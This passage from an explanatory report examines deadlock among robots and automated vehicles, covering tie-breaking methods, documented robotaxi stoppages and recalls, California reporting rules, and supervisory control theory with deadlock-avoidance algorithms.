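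3. Each robot follows its planner to its goal.

They prove that two robots do not fall back into deadlock if their goals are more than *D* apart. After the swap, each robot's goal lies on its own side, so the distance between the robots never shrinks again. They say the proof extends easily to three robots.

The shields do not operate in the second and third phases. Safety in those phases depends on a separate proof about the recovery manoeuvre, and that proof covers only the robots taking part. It does not rule out a collision with a pedestrian who walks into the circle. A recovery program for road vehicles would need to send its commands through a shield that still checks for road users outside the manoeuvre.

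Grover and colleagues tested the recovery program on small, wheeled Khepera IV robots. Two robots would deadlock only if they were perfectly aligned, which sensor noise made hard to arrange, so the researchers started them in deadlock. In the 2022 paper, three robots deadlocked on their own under the shields, and the program brought them to their goals. The researchers designed it for the triangle, the only three-robot deadlock they saw in tests, and left groups of four or more for later work.

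Two cars at the narrow passage could not use this manoeuvre. If they stood nose to nose with their centres 6 m apart, they would sweep a circle at least 11 m across, and cars cannot drive sideways. Both would also have to start at the same time and turn in the same direction. The equivalent for cars is for one of them to reverse. The northern car's shield would approve the crossing only if the southern car were at least 5.5 seconds from its entrance. The southern car, which is 5 m from that entrance, would therefore have to back up until it was 30 m away, which is impossible if other cars are waiting behind it.

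### Chance, convention and schedules

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) reviews the usual ways of breaking a deadlock. The simplest is to add a small random movement to each robot's command. This needs no communication and can work for many robots, but it takes them off their intended paths. Grover and colleagues object that the robots may deadlock again as soon as the random movement ends, because the same shields are still running. The movement can also violate the safety rule if the program adds it after the shield's check.

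A random command that the shield checks cannot break the deadlock at the passage, because each shield rejects every proposal to enter. Randomness can help only if the shields can assume more about the other car, for example that it will never enter an occupied passage. Each car may then drive up to its entrance as long as it can still stop there, and the first to enter may continue.

Under this assumption, each car could wait for a random time between 0 and 5 seconds before setting off. If a lead of half a second is enough for the other car to notice and stop, the cars tie 19% of the time. After a tie, both stop and draw new waiting times. The probability of three ties in a row is 0.7%.

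Engineers can also give every vehicle the same turning rule, such as always passing on the right. Two vehicles that meet head-on can then both turn right and pass each other, so they don't have to act differently. This requires a road wide enough for both vehicles, so the rule doesn't help in a single-lane passage. Chandra and colleagues note that such fixed rules work better than random movements, but that many fail with more than three robots.

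Giving priority to the first car to arrive is easy to program, and it works at the passage if both cars identify the same car as first. If they arrive 0.1 seconds apart and each car's sensor can be off by 0.2 seconds, each may register the other as first and yield. Chandra and colleagues add that the rule can cause long waits and congestion when several vehicles arrive together.

Reservations avoid such disagreements because a common scheduler assigns each vehicle a time slot, based on its expected arrival time and how long it needs to clear. At the passage, the northern car might receive the first 6 seconds and the southern car the next 6. In an auction, vehicles instead bid for their place in the order. Both methods need a communication link and some assurance that vehicles will follow the schedule, and the shields must take that assurance into account. If the southern car's shield is still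 designed for a northern car that may come at any time, it will reject the crossing even during the southern car's own slot.

### Making one vehicle faster than the other

Chandra and colleagues' method acts before the vehicles have stopped. They define a social mini-game as a situation in which the preferred paths of at least two robots conflict for some period, typically because the robots are approaching a doorway or a corridor crossing. People usually resolve such conflicts by changing their speed slightly, and the method imitates this. The robots stay on their paths, but one moves at least twice as fast as the other.

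The factor of two comes from a short calculation. Suppose two robots of length *l* approach the same point at nearly the same speed, both at a distance *d* from it. One of them has to cover *d* + *l* to get completely past the point before the other has covered *d*. The ratio of their speeds must therefore be at least

1 + *l*/*d*.

When the robots are one length away, the ratio of their speeds has to be 2. A smaller ratio is enough further away, but at half a length it has to be 3, so the robots need to adjust their speeds early. For a passage, *l* also includes the passage's length. Two moving cars would need a ratio of 2 when they are 25 m from the ends of the 20 m passage, and 6 when they are 5 m away.

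Each robot monitors the angle between the line joining it to the other robot and their relative velocity. The angle is zero in a symmetric approach. If it is below about 18°, which corresponds to a speed ratio of less than 2, the program makes the smallest combined change to the two speeds that raises the ratio to 2. For example, robots travelling at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s would change to 1.16 and 0.58 m/s. For three robots at a doorway, Chandra and colleagues found by trial that the second should travel at half the speed of the fastest, and the third at a third of it.

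If the speeds are exactly equal, the smallest change is not unique and the program needs another tie-breaker. Chandra and colleagues use an auction run by a central program, but expect to need it rarely because real speeds almost always differ a little. The robots also have to measure this difference correctly, because if each mistakenly judges itself slower, both slow down and remain tied.

For robots controlled by acceleration, the speed change passes through the shield because the speed ratio is a constraint in the same optimisation as the safety condition. For robots controlled directly by velocity, the program changes the speed after the optimisation, so the safety margin must be larger to cover the change. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may have no solution for some robots with limited controls.

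Chandra and colleagues tested a method for resolving deadlock in simulation and on real robots, including small F1/10 cars, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. The test area measured 3 m by 3 m. In one test, robots started about 1.8 m from a doorway roughly 0.5 m wide. In another, they met where corridors 1.5 to 2 m wide crossed. Chandra and colleagues report that their robots changed speed less on average and stayed closer to their paths than robots using other methods, and that they got through at the same rate as people. The Jackal and Spot cannot exceed 1.5 m/s, so these tests provide little evidence about cars at road speeds.

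The method would not suit the merging car. Vehicles at a crossing can keep different speeds until one has passed, but a merging car has to match the speed of the traffic. Slowing down to let another vehicle go first would therefore only lengthen the gap it needs.

### Building the right of way into the shield

The coupled barrier approach puts the tie-breaker and the safety rule into a single optimisation for all the robots. A central computer receives every robot's position and speed and chooses all their accelerations together. The robots travel along straight corridors that meet at one point. The safety rule allows at most one robot at a time inside a circle around that point. The circle's radius depends on the robots' stopping distances.

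The optimisation keeps each robot close to its planner's command but also includes a cost for how the robots' accelerations combine. A table of numbers called the yielding matrix sets this cost. For two robots with accelerations *u*₁ and *u*₂, the cost is, apart from a constant,

(*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁)*u*₁*u*₂ − *a*(*q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁)(*u*₁ − *u*₂),

where *a* is the maximum braking and *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₁ are entries in the matrix. If *q*₁₂ is larger than *q*₂₁, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield.

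In the simulations, two robots started from rest 30 m from the crossing, with a target speed of 3 m/s. With *q*₁₂ = 2, *q*₂₁ = 1 and most of the weight on following the planners, the formula gave initial accelerations of 3.0 and 2.9 m/s², a small difference, but enough to break the symmetry. Both robots sped up at first, and robot 2 slowed down near the crossing. With *q*₁₂ = 0.1, *q*₂₁ = 0.05 and most of the weight on the yielding cost, robot 2 initially accelerated at only 0.8 m/s² and crossed later. Swapping the values of *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₁ in the first setting reversed the crossing order.

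The matrix sets a preferred order that the robots can depart from. In one simulation, robot 1 had precedence but failed and braked hard 10 m before the crossing, and robot 2 went first. If robot 1 fails inside the circle, robot 2 stops at the edge and stays there. This is not deadlock, because robot 2 has no safe way forward.

The paper proves that the robots cannot all be at a standstill with zero commands before any of them has cleared the crossing. The proof requires that every planner commands forward acceleration when all the robots are stationary, and that one robot has precedence over each of the others. The safety condition does not prevent the robot with precedence from starting, because a stationary robot's acceleration has no immediate effect on the barrier function. The researchers also let the optimisation exceed the safety limit slightly so that it always has a solution, and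 they enlarge the safety margin to compensate.

A learned planner may fail to meet the condition on forward acceleration. If its training data include drivers waiting for each other, it may propose waiting when all the vehicles have stopped. The theorem also covers only the first robot to cross. Suppose one robot has precedence over robots 1, 2 and 3, but robot 1 goes before robot 2, robot 2 before robot 3, and robot 3 before robot 1. After the first robot has left, none of the three has precedence over both of the others, so the condition on precedence no longer holds. Engineers can avoid this by ranking all the robots in a single order.

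### Beside human drivers

Several of these methods assume that every vehicle runs the same program or obeys the same computer. On a public road, the vehicle at the other end of the passage may have a human driver:

| Method | What the vehicles must share | Use beside a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Random waiting time | The rule that nobody enters an occupied passage | Possible if the driver follows the rule |
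| Common turning rule | The side on which to pass | Possible where the road is wide enough |
| Priority by arrival | The same view of who came first | Possible if the arrivals are clearly apart |
| Reservation or auction | A communication link and a scheduler | Not without a link to the driver |
| Rotation after a deadlock | The same program and starting time | No |
| Speed ratio | Accurate measurements of each other's speed | Possible if the driver keeps a steady speed |
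| Yielding matrix | A computer that controls every vehicle | No |

Chandra and colleagues adapt their method to people by having the robot make the whole speed change. If a robot at 0.9 m/s meets a person walking at 1.0 m/s, it slows to 0.5 m/s. If the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s and the person at 0.9 m/s, the robot should speed up to 1.8 m/s, but a robot limited to 1.5 m/s cannot. The calculation also assumes that the person does not react. If the person yields by slowing to 0.5 m/s as well, the two are tied again.

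An automated car that meets a human driver at a passage could first signal that it is yielding by stopping well back. Most drivers would take this as an invitation to go. But if the driver also waits, the car has to go first, and its shield will not allow this under worst-case assumptions. The shield could approve the crossing if it were allowed to assume that a driver who sees a car in the passage will stay out. This assumption is reasonable for a careful driver, but it is weaker than a guarantee about another car's program.

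### When a tie-breaker creates a new circle

A rule that settles every tie between two vehicles can still deadlock a larger group. In many countries, drivers at an unmarked junction must give way to traffic from the right. With two cars on neighbouring approaches, the rule always lets one go first. With cars on all four approaches, each has another car on its right, so all four wait. Priority by arrival can fail in the same way if the cars estimate different arrival orders. Car A may estimate that B arrived first, B that C did, and C that A did, so all three wait.

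Vehicles cannot wait for each other in a circle if they all use the same numbered list of vehicles and each waits only for those with lower numbers. The numbers fall at every step along the chain of waiting, so the chain cannot return to where it started, however many vehicles there are.

The vehicles can still all be left waiting if the first one on the list has broken down or its shield keeps it stopped. The scheduler can move a vehicle to the back of the list if it has not started within, say, 5 seconds of its turn. But the vehicle might start just as the scheduler gives the turn to the next one, and then both would head for the passage. The shields therefore have to keep checking after the scheduler has chosen an order. If they stop both vehicles, the scheduler has to assign the turn again, and if this keeps happening, the deadlock has become livelock.

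## Stopped robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver, have repeatedly stopped and blocked traffic on city streets. Some developers build checking layers into their software, but the public record rarely shows whether a shield caused a stop. Bystanders and reporters see only a stationary car, which looks the same whether a shield is rejecting every command, the planner is proposing to wait, a sensor has failed or the car has lost its radio link. No public evidence shows that a shield caused any of the stops described below.

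### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and knocked out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo explained why a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from staff before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that the delayed answers added to the congestion in some cases. It attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of disabled lights.

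The company did not publish how many cars got stuck, so the figure of 7,000 crossings does not give a failure rate. The figure also does not show how long each crossing took, so a car that waited 20 minutes for an answer and then drove on would still count as having crossed.

A robotaxi was in deadlock if it stood waiting for an answer while other vehicles took turns through the junction. The car in the first section that waits for an operator after its obstacle has cleared is deadlocked in the same way. A robotaxi stuck behind a deadlocked one was in a traffic jam rather than in deadlock itself.

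Like a shield, the confirmation check holds the car until a condition is met. However, a shield tests a command against a model of possible collisions, while the confirmation check requires a person to confirm whether the car has understood the scene. The power cut is the best-documented case of a precaution stopping robotaxis, but Waymo's account does not identify the component that sent the requests or kept the cars stationary, so it is not known whether a shield stopped them.

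Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. It is addressing the problem by sending the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively. As when the car in the crossing game is shown the gaps in traffic, the added information removes the reason to wait. However, reducing the number of checks also gives staff less opportunity to catch a mistake.

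During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Telling a car to pull over helps only if it can still reach the kerb.

### How the backlog grows

A check that depends on people has a limited capacity. Suppose cars send λ requests a minute and staff answer μ. If λ is larger than μ, the number of requests waiting after *t* minutes is

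*N* = (λ − μ)*t*,

and a new request waits *N*/μ minutes for its answer.

The following numbers are illustrative, since Waymo's account gives no figures for requests or staff. Cars send 40 requests a minute for 20 minutes and then 20 a minute, while staff answer 30 a minute throughout:

| Minutes since the spike began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.7 minutes |
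| 10 | 100 | 3.3 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 6.7 minutes |
| 30 | 100 | 3.3 minutes |
| 40 | 0 | None |

Over the 40 minutes, the cars send an average of 30 requests a minute, exactly what the staff can handle. A company that staffed for that average would still leave some cars waiting nearly 7 minutes. In a smaller power cut with 10 requests a minute, the same staff would have no backlog, so handling small outages well is little evidence that a company can handle a large one.

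The delay also spreads to other traffic. If a lane would otherwise let one vehicle through every 8 seconds, a robotaxi stopped at the front for 6.7 minutes holds up 50 vehicles. Some of those may be robotaxis that then request help too, which lengthens the queue.

Late answers can also be useless. A staff member's confirmation that a signal is dark is probably still right 7 minutes later, but an answer about whether the junction is clear may be out of date within seconds, and the car then has to send another request.

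In the example, the company would need a third more staff or a quarter fewer requests to stop the backlog from growing. Waymo's update is designed to reduce requests.

### Remote assistance as a way out of deadlock

A stopped car can get help from a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice while it continues to drive itself, or from a remote driver, who operates it directly. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) aligns the definitions of both roles with the SAE J3016 industry standard.

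Remote assistance works best when the car cannot reliably interpret its surroundings. A remote assistant can confirm that a signal is dark or that a parked lorry will not move. The assistant can also resolve a deadlock between two cars from the same company at a narrow passage by instructing the first to wait and the second to go. This works only if the second car's shield treats the first car's commitment to wait as reliable.

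The merging car at the end of its entry lane is a harder case. Its shield rejects the merge because the gaps are too short. If the shield still checks the car's commands, it will reject the assistant's suggestion for the same reason. If the assistant can switch the shield off, the car may move, but the safety proof no longer applies. A remote driver faces the same traffic and sees it with a delay. If the total delay is half a second, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s on the main road moves 5 m before the remote driver's response takes effect.

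Some blocked cars need help in a particular order. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that images from the power cut showed some robotaxis blocking others. Suppose car A is waiting at a junction for confirmation and car B is stuck behind it. If both ask for help and staff answer B first, neither car can move. The commentary argues that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because staff need to know which car is blocking which. The wait-for graph described earlier contains this information.

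Other obstacles have to be removed by someone at the vehicle, because a remote assistant can recognise them but can't move them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

After complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, California passed a law in 2024 that requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line and lets emergency officials move a car or have it moved. Under the rules that followed, officials can also order robotaxis out of an area. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. A deadlocked car may be unable to follow that instruction.

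### Flooded streets, fireworks and stoppages elsewhere

On Wednesday 18 November 2026, central San Francisco had 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars were stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One had stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside. After half an hour of failed attempts, the company's operators moved it remotely to the right-hand lane. The report does not make clear whether they drove the car or gave it instructions.

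News accounts do not establish why the cars stopped. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one as "disabled", which could mean that water had damaged it or only that it was not moving. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls the cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. A car with water in its electronics has broken down, and one that stops because the water is too deep and it has no other route is behaving correctly. Only a working car that stays stopped despite having a passable route is in deadlock. Engadget mentions other vehicles driving around a stopped Waymo in a flooded crosswalk, which suggests that there was a way past, although the robotaxi may not have been able to take it from where it stood.

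Six months earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars for the opposite fault. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The company then tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. None of these accounts establishes that this extra caution caused the November stops, and the recall concerned faster roads.

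Waymo resumed service the next day, but paused it again at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, this time before the next storms arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company's aim of keeping "transit corridors clear for first responders". Pausing early keeps cars from blocking flooded streets, but Waymo carries no passengers during the pause.

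Less is known about the other stoppages. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists disruption during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's difficulties but gives no technical cause. Large crowds and closed streets can block any car, so the disruption is not evidence that a safety shield stopped the robotaxis.

In March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. When so many cars stop in one incident, a shared cause, such as a failed server or network, is more likely than 100 separate traffic problems. An error in a shield used by all the cars could have the same visible effect. A robotaxi standoff in Miami Beach is also hard to classify. Vehicles may face each other because each is yielding, as at the narrow passage, or because one has failed and the other has no room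 to pass. Neither incident is known to involve a shield.

### Cars that should have held back

Robotaxis also make the opposite mistake, driving on when they should stay put. In November 2026, this led California to ban Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company updated the software, made more remote assistance available for cars that enter such zones, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

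The second reason matters for shields because a program that forbids every path near one hazard may leave a closed lane as the only path it allows. It is unclear from the filing whether a planner or a shield set these priorities.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that people can work on the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

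California's DMV imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. At the end of November, the company was still working on a lasting remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

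A shield that forbids only collisions might have allowed all of this, because a closed lane contains nothing to hit until the car reaches the workers, and a patrol car leaves room to pass. Such a shield lets a car drive where it shouldn't, as well as stand still for too long.

A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that prompted it, on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the officer was temporarily hidden, and that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

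A car can avoid this mistake by remembering the officer's last instruction. But if the officer leaves while hidden from view, a car that remembers the instruction indefinitely will never move. The software needs a rule that keeps an instruction in force long enough to avoid the original mistake, but not so long that the car stays stopped after the officer has gone.

An earlier recall provides the clearest evidence that a feature meant to keep traffic moving can cause a safety violation. American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software is designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus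 but drove on while children might still have been crossing, because the software determined that the cars were obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour and no collisions. It changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

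In 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, made errors both by stopping and by moving. In August, they froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car correctly stopped, but then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about 6 m), which made the injury worse.

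### Counting unplanned stops

No one appears to have published a count of unplanned stops per mile for any robotaxi fleet. Mileage figures are available, such as the California State Assembly's report that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Companies also have to report crashes to NHTSA, which received 927 reports in the year before June 2026. But California's DMV learned of stranded cars only from news reports and social media.

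The earliest evidence comes from emergency calls. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described robotaxi stops that lasted from minutes to hours. It thought these were probably a fraction of the total, because most of the reports concerned late-night hours, when few people are out, and many witnesses would not think to call an emergency number. The reports were concentrated on downtown streets, bus routes and cycle routes. Cars may stop most often in these places, or stopped cars may just annoy more people there.

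California's April 2026 rules require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations," in which a driverless car is in an active traffic lane, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it, in person or remotely. Each report must include how long the car was stopped there, what the company tried before a person took over, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped together.

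This definition leaves out many deadlocks. A robotaxi that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself does not count as immobilized, because nobody retrieved or drove it. The Assembly uses the December power cut as an example of immobilization, but also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips. Read literally, the definition would exclude the cars that did so without a human driver.

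The same rules abolished disengagement reports, which had recorded when test cars switched out of automated mode. The California DMV wanted figures on system failures instead of "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". A shield that works as designed but holds a car back needlessly is a conservative safety practice, not a system failure.

Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s. A shield that brakes at 8 m/s² would soon meet these thresholds, but one that keeps the brakes on in a stationary car never would, because the car has no speed to lose.

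The Assembly's list of contents for an immobilization report does not include the planner's proposed command, which would help show whether a shield is keeping the car stopped.

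## What industrial control teaches about supervisors that block

Factories and chemical plants have used automatic supervisors for decades, and a needless stop there immediately costs money. Control engineers responded by developing a mathematical theory of supervisors that always leave a way to finish the task. Designers of industrial safety systems also calculate how often a system will stop a plant needlessly. Nobody seems to have published that figure for robotaxis.

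### Plants, events and supervisors

Control engineers call the machinery under a supervisor the plant. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe it as a set of states and the events, such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown", that move it from one state to another. The basic model includes the order of events but not their timing. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, but it has no influence over others, such as a breakdown, which are known as uncontrollable events. The engineers also mark the states in which a task is complete.

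*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a supervisor for a coffee machine. The supervisor cannot stop a customer from pressing the button, but it can disable brewing until the machine has ground beans. If two recipes are acceptable, it leaves both available and the machine picks one. The supervisor works like a shield that gives the planner a list of permitted actions.

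A supervisor is nonblocking if the plant can still complete a task from every state it can reach under the supervisor's control. For a production line, according to Ehlers and colleagues, this means the line can finish assembling the product and return all its components to their initial states.

A computer can find such a supervisor with a simple loop:

1. Delete the forbidden states.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
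3. Delete every state from which no sequence of the remaining events leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything.

The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads to a deleted state. Without step 3, the computation is much the same as the one for the safety game. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed that such a computation ends after finitely many steps when finite automata describe the plant and the requirement.

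The result is maximally permissive, meaning it allows everything that any other safe, nonblocking supervisor for the same model allows. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best supervisor may not exist when the model includes communication delays, which are hard to avoid between cars.

### Two carts and two track segments

Suppose two automated carts share a corridor made of a left and a right track segment, each with room for one cart. Cart A crosses from left to right and cart B from right to left. They move one at a time and cannot reverse. The task is complete when both have crossed. Each cart can be waiting outside, on its first segment, on its second segment or finished, which gives 16 combinations:

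| | B waiting | B on right segment | B on left segment | B finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A waiting** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **A on left segment** | Allowed | Deadlock | Collision | Allowed |
| **A on right segment** | Allowed | Collision | Unreachable | Allowed |
| **A finished** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Task complete |

A supervisor that enforces only safety removes the two collision states but still lets A enter the left segment while B is on the right one. Each cart then occupies the segment the other needs. Either move would cause a collision, so the supervisor disables both.

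A nonblocking supervisor also deletes the deadlock state in step 3, because the task can't be completed from it. It therefore disables the step that leads there, so A may not enter while B is on the right segment, and B may not enter while A is on the left one. In the 12 remaining states, at most one cart is in the corridor. The shields at the narrow passage enforced the same rule, but an engineer had to write it for them.

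The supervisor lets either cart go first. A rule that A always goes first would also be safe and nonblocking, but it would not be maximally permissive, because it would hold B back even if A were an hour late.

Separate supervisors can still block each other. Suppose one requires cart A to go first and another requires cart B to go first. Either supervisor would work alone, but a cart needs permission from both, so neither cart enters. Under Ramadge and Wonham's exact test, every sequence of events that could lead to completion under each supervisor alone must also have a continuation that completes the task under both. Running this test on two makes of automated car would require models of both shields.

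As in the safety game, every added machine multiplies the number of states, so the computation becomes too large for big plants.

### Why a nonblocking supervisor can still leave a cart waiting

If a forklift driven by a person replaces cart B, the supervisor can hold the forklift at the border between the segments but can't keep it out of the corridor. Step 2 deletes the state in which A is on the right segment and the forklift is waiting, because the forklift could drive into A. Step 3 then deletes the state in which A is on the left segment and the forklift is waiting, because A can no longer move on safely. Cart A therefore has to wait until the forklift has crossed.

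If the forklift driver has gone home, A waits forever. The supervisor is still nonblocking, because the driver could come back and cross. The theory thus assumes the worst about uncontrollable events when it checks safety, but it only requires that helpful ones be possible when it checks whether the task can be completed.

*A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) makes the same distinction between a nonblocking supervisor, under which the system can reach a marked state, and liveness, which guarantees that the system will keep returning to one. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) gives an example in which an earlier method, though designed for unending tasks, does not ensure liveness. The robot can move forever without repeatedly returning to the states it is supposed to revisit.

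Work on road traffic also uses "non-blocking" in a weaker sense. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016) proves that its supervisor is "non-blocking", meaning only that it never runs out of safe commands. This is also the sense in which the shield at the crossing "cannot deadlock".

A classical supervisor only permits or forbids events, whereas a shield that brakes causes one. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force certain events before an uncontrollable one occurs. The supervisor could then let A go first and force it through the corridor before the forklift enters. But the basic model doesn't include time, so engineers would have to check separately that A is fast enough.

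### Sharing track without deadlock

Computer scientists met the same problem when several programs competed for memory and printers. They found that a deadlock requires four conditions, all of which hold for the two carts:

- Only one cart at a time can use a segment.
- Each cart keeps its segment while it waits for the next.
- Nobody can take a segment away from a cart.
- The carts wait for each other in a circle.

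Removing any one of these prevents the deadlock. A passing place removes the first, and a rule that a cart must reserve both segments before entering removes the second. If the carts could reverse, a supervisor could order one to give up its segment.

The designers can also leave the conditions in place and check each request. The Banker's algorithm does this for programs that declare in advance the most they will ever need. It grants a request only if the programs could still all finish, one after another, even if each asked for its maximum. Suppose a warehouse has ten identical trolleys and three jobs:

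| Job | Trolleys held | Maximum needed | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The three free trolleys are enough to finish B, which then returns all five of its trolleys. That is enough for A, and then for C. If C now requests one more trolley, the algorithm denies the request because only two would be left, and no job would be guaranteed to finish with those.

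*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that the method is little used in practice because maximum needs are often unknown and reserving resources for them leaves equipment idle. The method also does not fit mobile robots directly, because they compete for space as they move rather than drawing on a fixed stock of resources.

Exact deadlock avoidance is also computationally hard, because deciding whether a state can still lead to completion is NP-hard in general, as Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenRing*. No known method solves every case quickly. If every resource has room for at least two users, however, looking one step ahead is enough to avoid deadlock. Resources that hold only one user are harder, as a longer corridor shows. If A is on the left segment and B is on the right, with one empty segment between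 them, either cart can still move, but they are already bound to get stuck.

A simpler way to prevent deadlock is to limit the number of vehicles. *Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (2011) derives such a limit for automated guided vehicles (AGVs), the driverless carts that carry goods around factories and warehouses.

### A guard for any planner

Lin and colleagues use the one-step check in a guard that works much like a shield for a whole fleet. Their AGVs drive on one-way segments that meet at crossings, and each segment has room for at least two stopped vehicles. If all four segments around a block are full and the front vehicle on each needs to enter the next, none of these vehicles can move. Eight vehicles can cause this deadlock when each segment holds two.

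Before a vehicle takes the last place on a segment, the guard checks which segment the front vehicle there is due to enter next. If that segment is also full, the guard checks the front vehicle on that one, and so on. It refuses the move if the chain returns to the segment where it started. The guard runs a similar check when the planner changes a route, since a new destination can also complete a cycle.

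The planner also proposes the order in which vehicles pass each crossing. An inconsistent order can stop all traffic even when every segment has free places, because each vehicle waits for another to go first. The guard therefore ignores the order at any crossing that no vehicle has passed for a set time (10 seconds in the experiments).

Lin and colleagues prove that no planner can make the vehicles fill such a ring, even if it fails or proposes the worst possible routes. They also prove that traffic keeps moving once temporary disturbances have ended, and that the floor empties if no more vehicles enter. The proofs cover learned planners, although the tests used conventional ones. Without the guard, three planners whose crossing orders were binding deadlocked in 80 of 126 simulated runs. With it, none of the 126 runs deadlocked. A wider comparison on two of the floors gave these results:

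| Method | Runs that deadlocked | Vehicles leaving per minute | Same, with heavy disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with a planner | 0 of 48 | 49 | 41 |
| Guard alone, fixed routes | 0 of 48 | 43 | 33 |
| Planner alone | 6 of 48 | 46 | 34 |
| First come, first served | 36 of 36 | 1 | 0 |

Under heavy disturbance, 40% of the vehicles stopped once for 5 to 10 seconds, and the coordinating computer received data about the floor half a second late. In this comparison, preventing deadlock did not reduce traffic flow, but guaranteeing no deadlock still caps it. If vehicles may stop at any time but must never stop in a crossing, a segment with *B* places that takes *T* seconds to drive can carry at most *B*/*T* vehicles per second. With two places and 8 seconds, that is one vehicle every 4 seconds.

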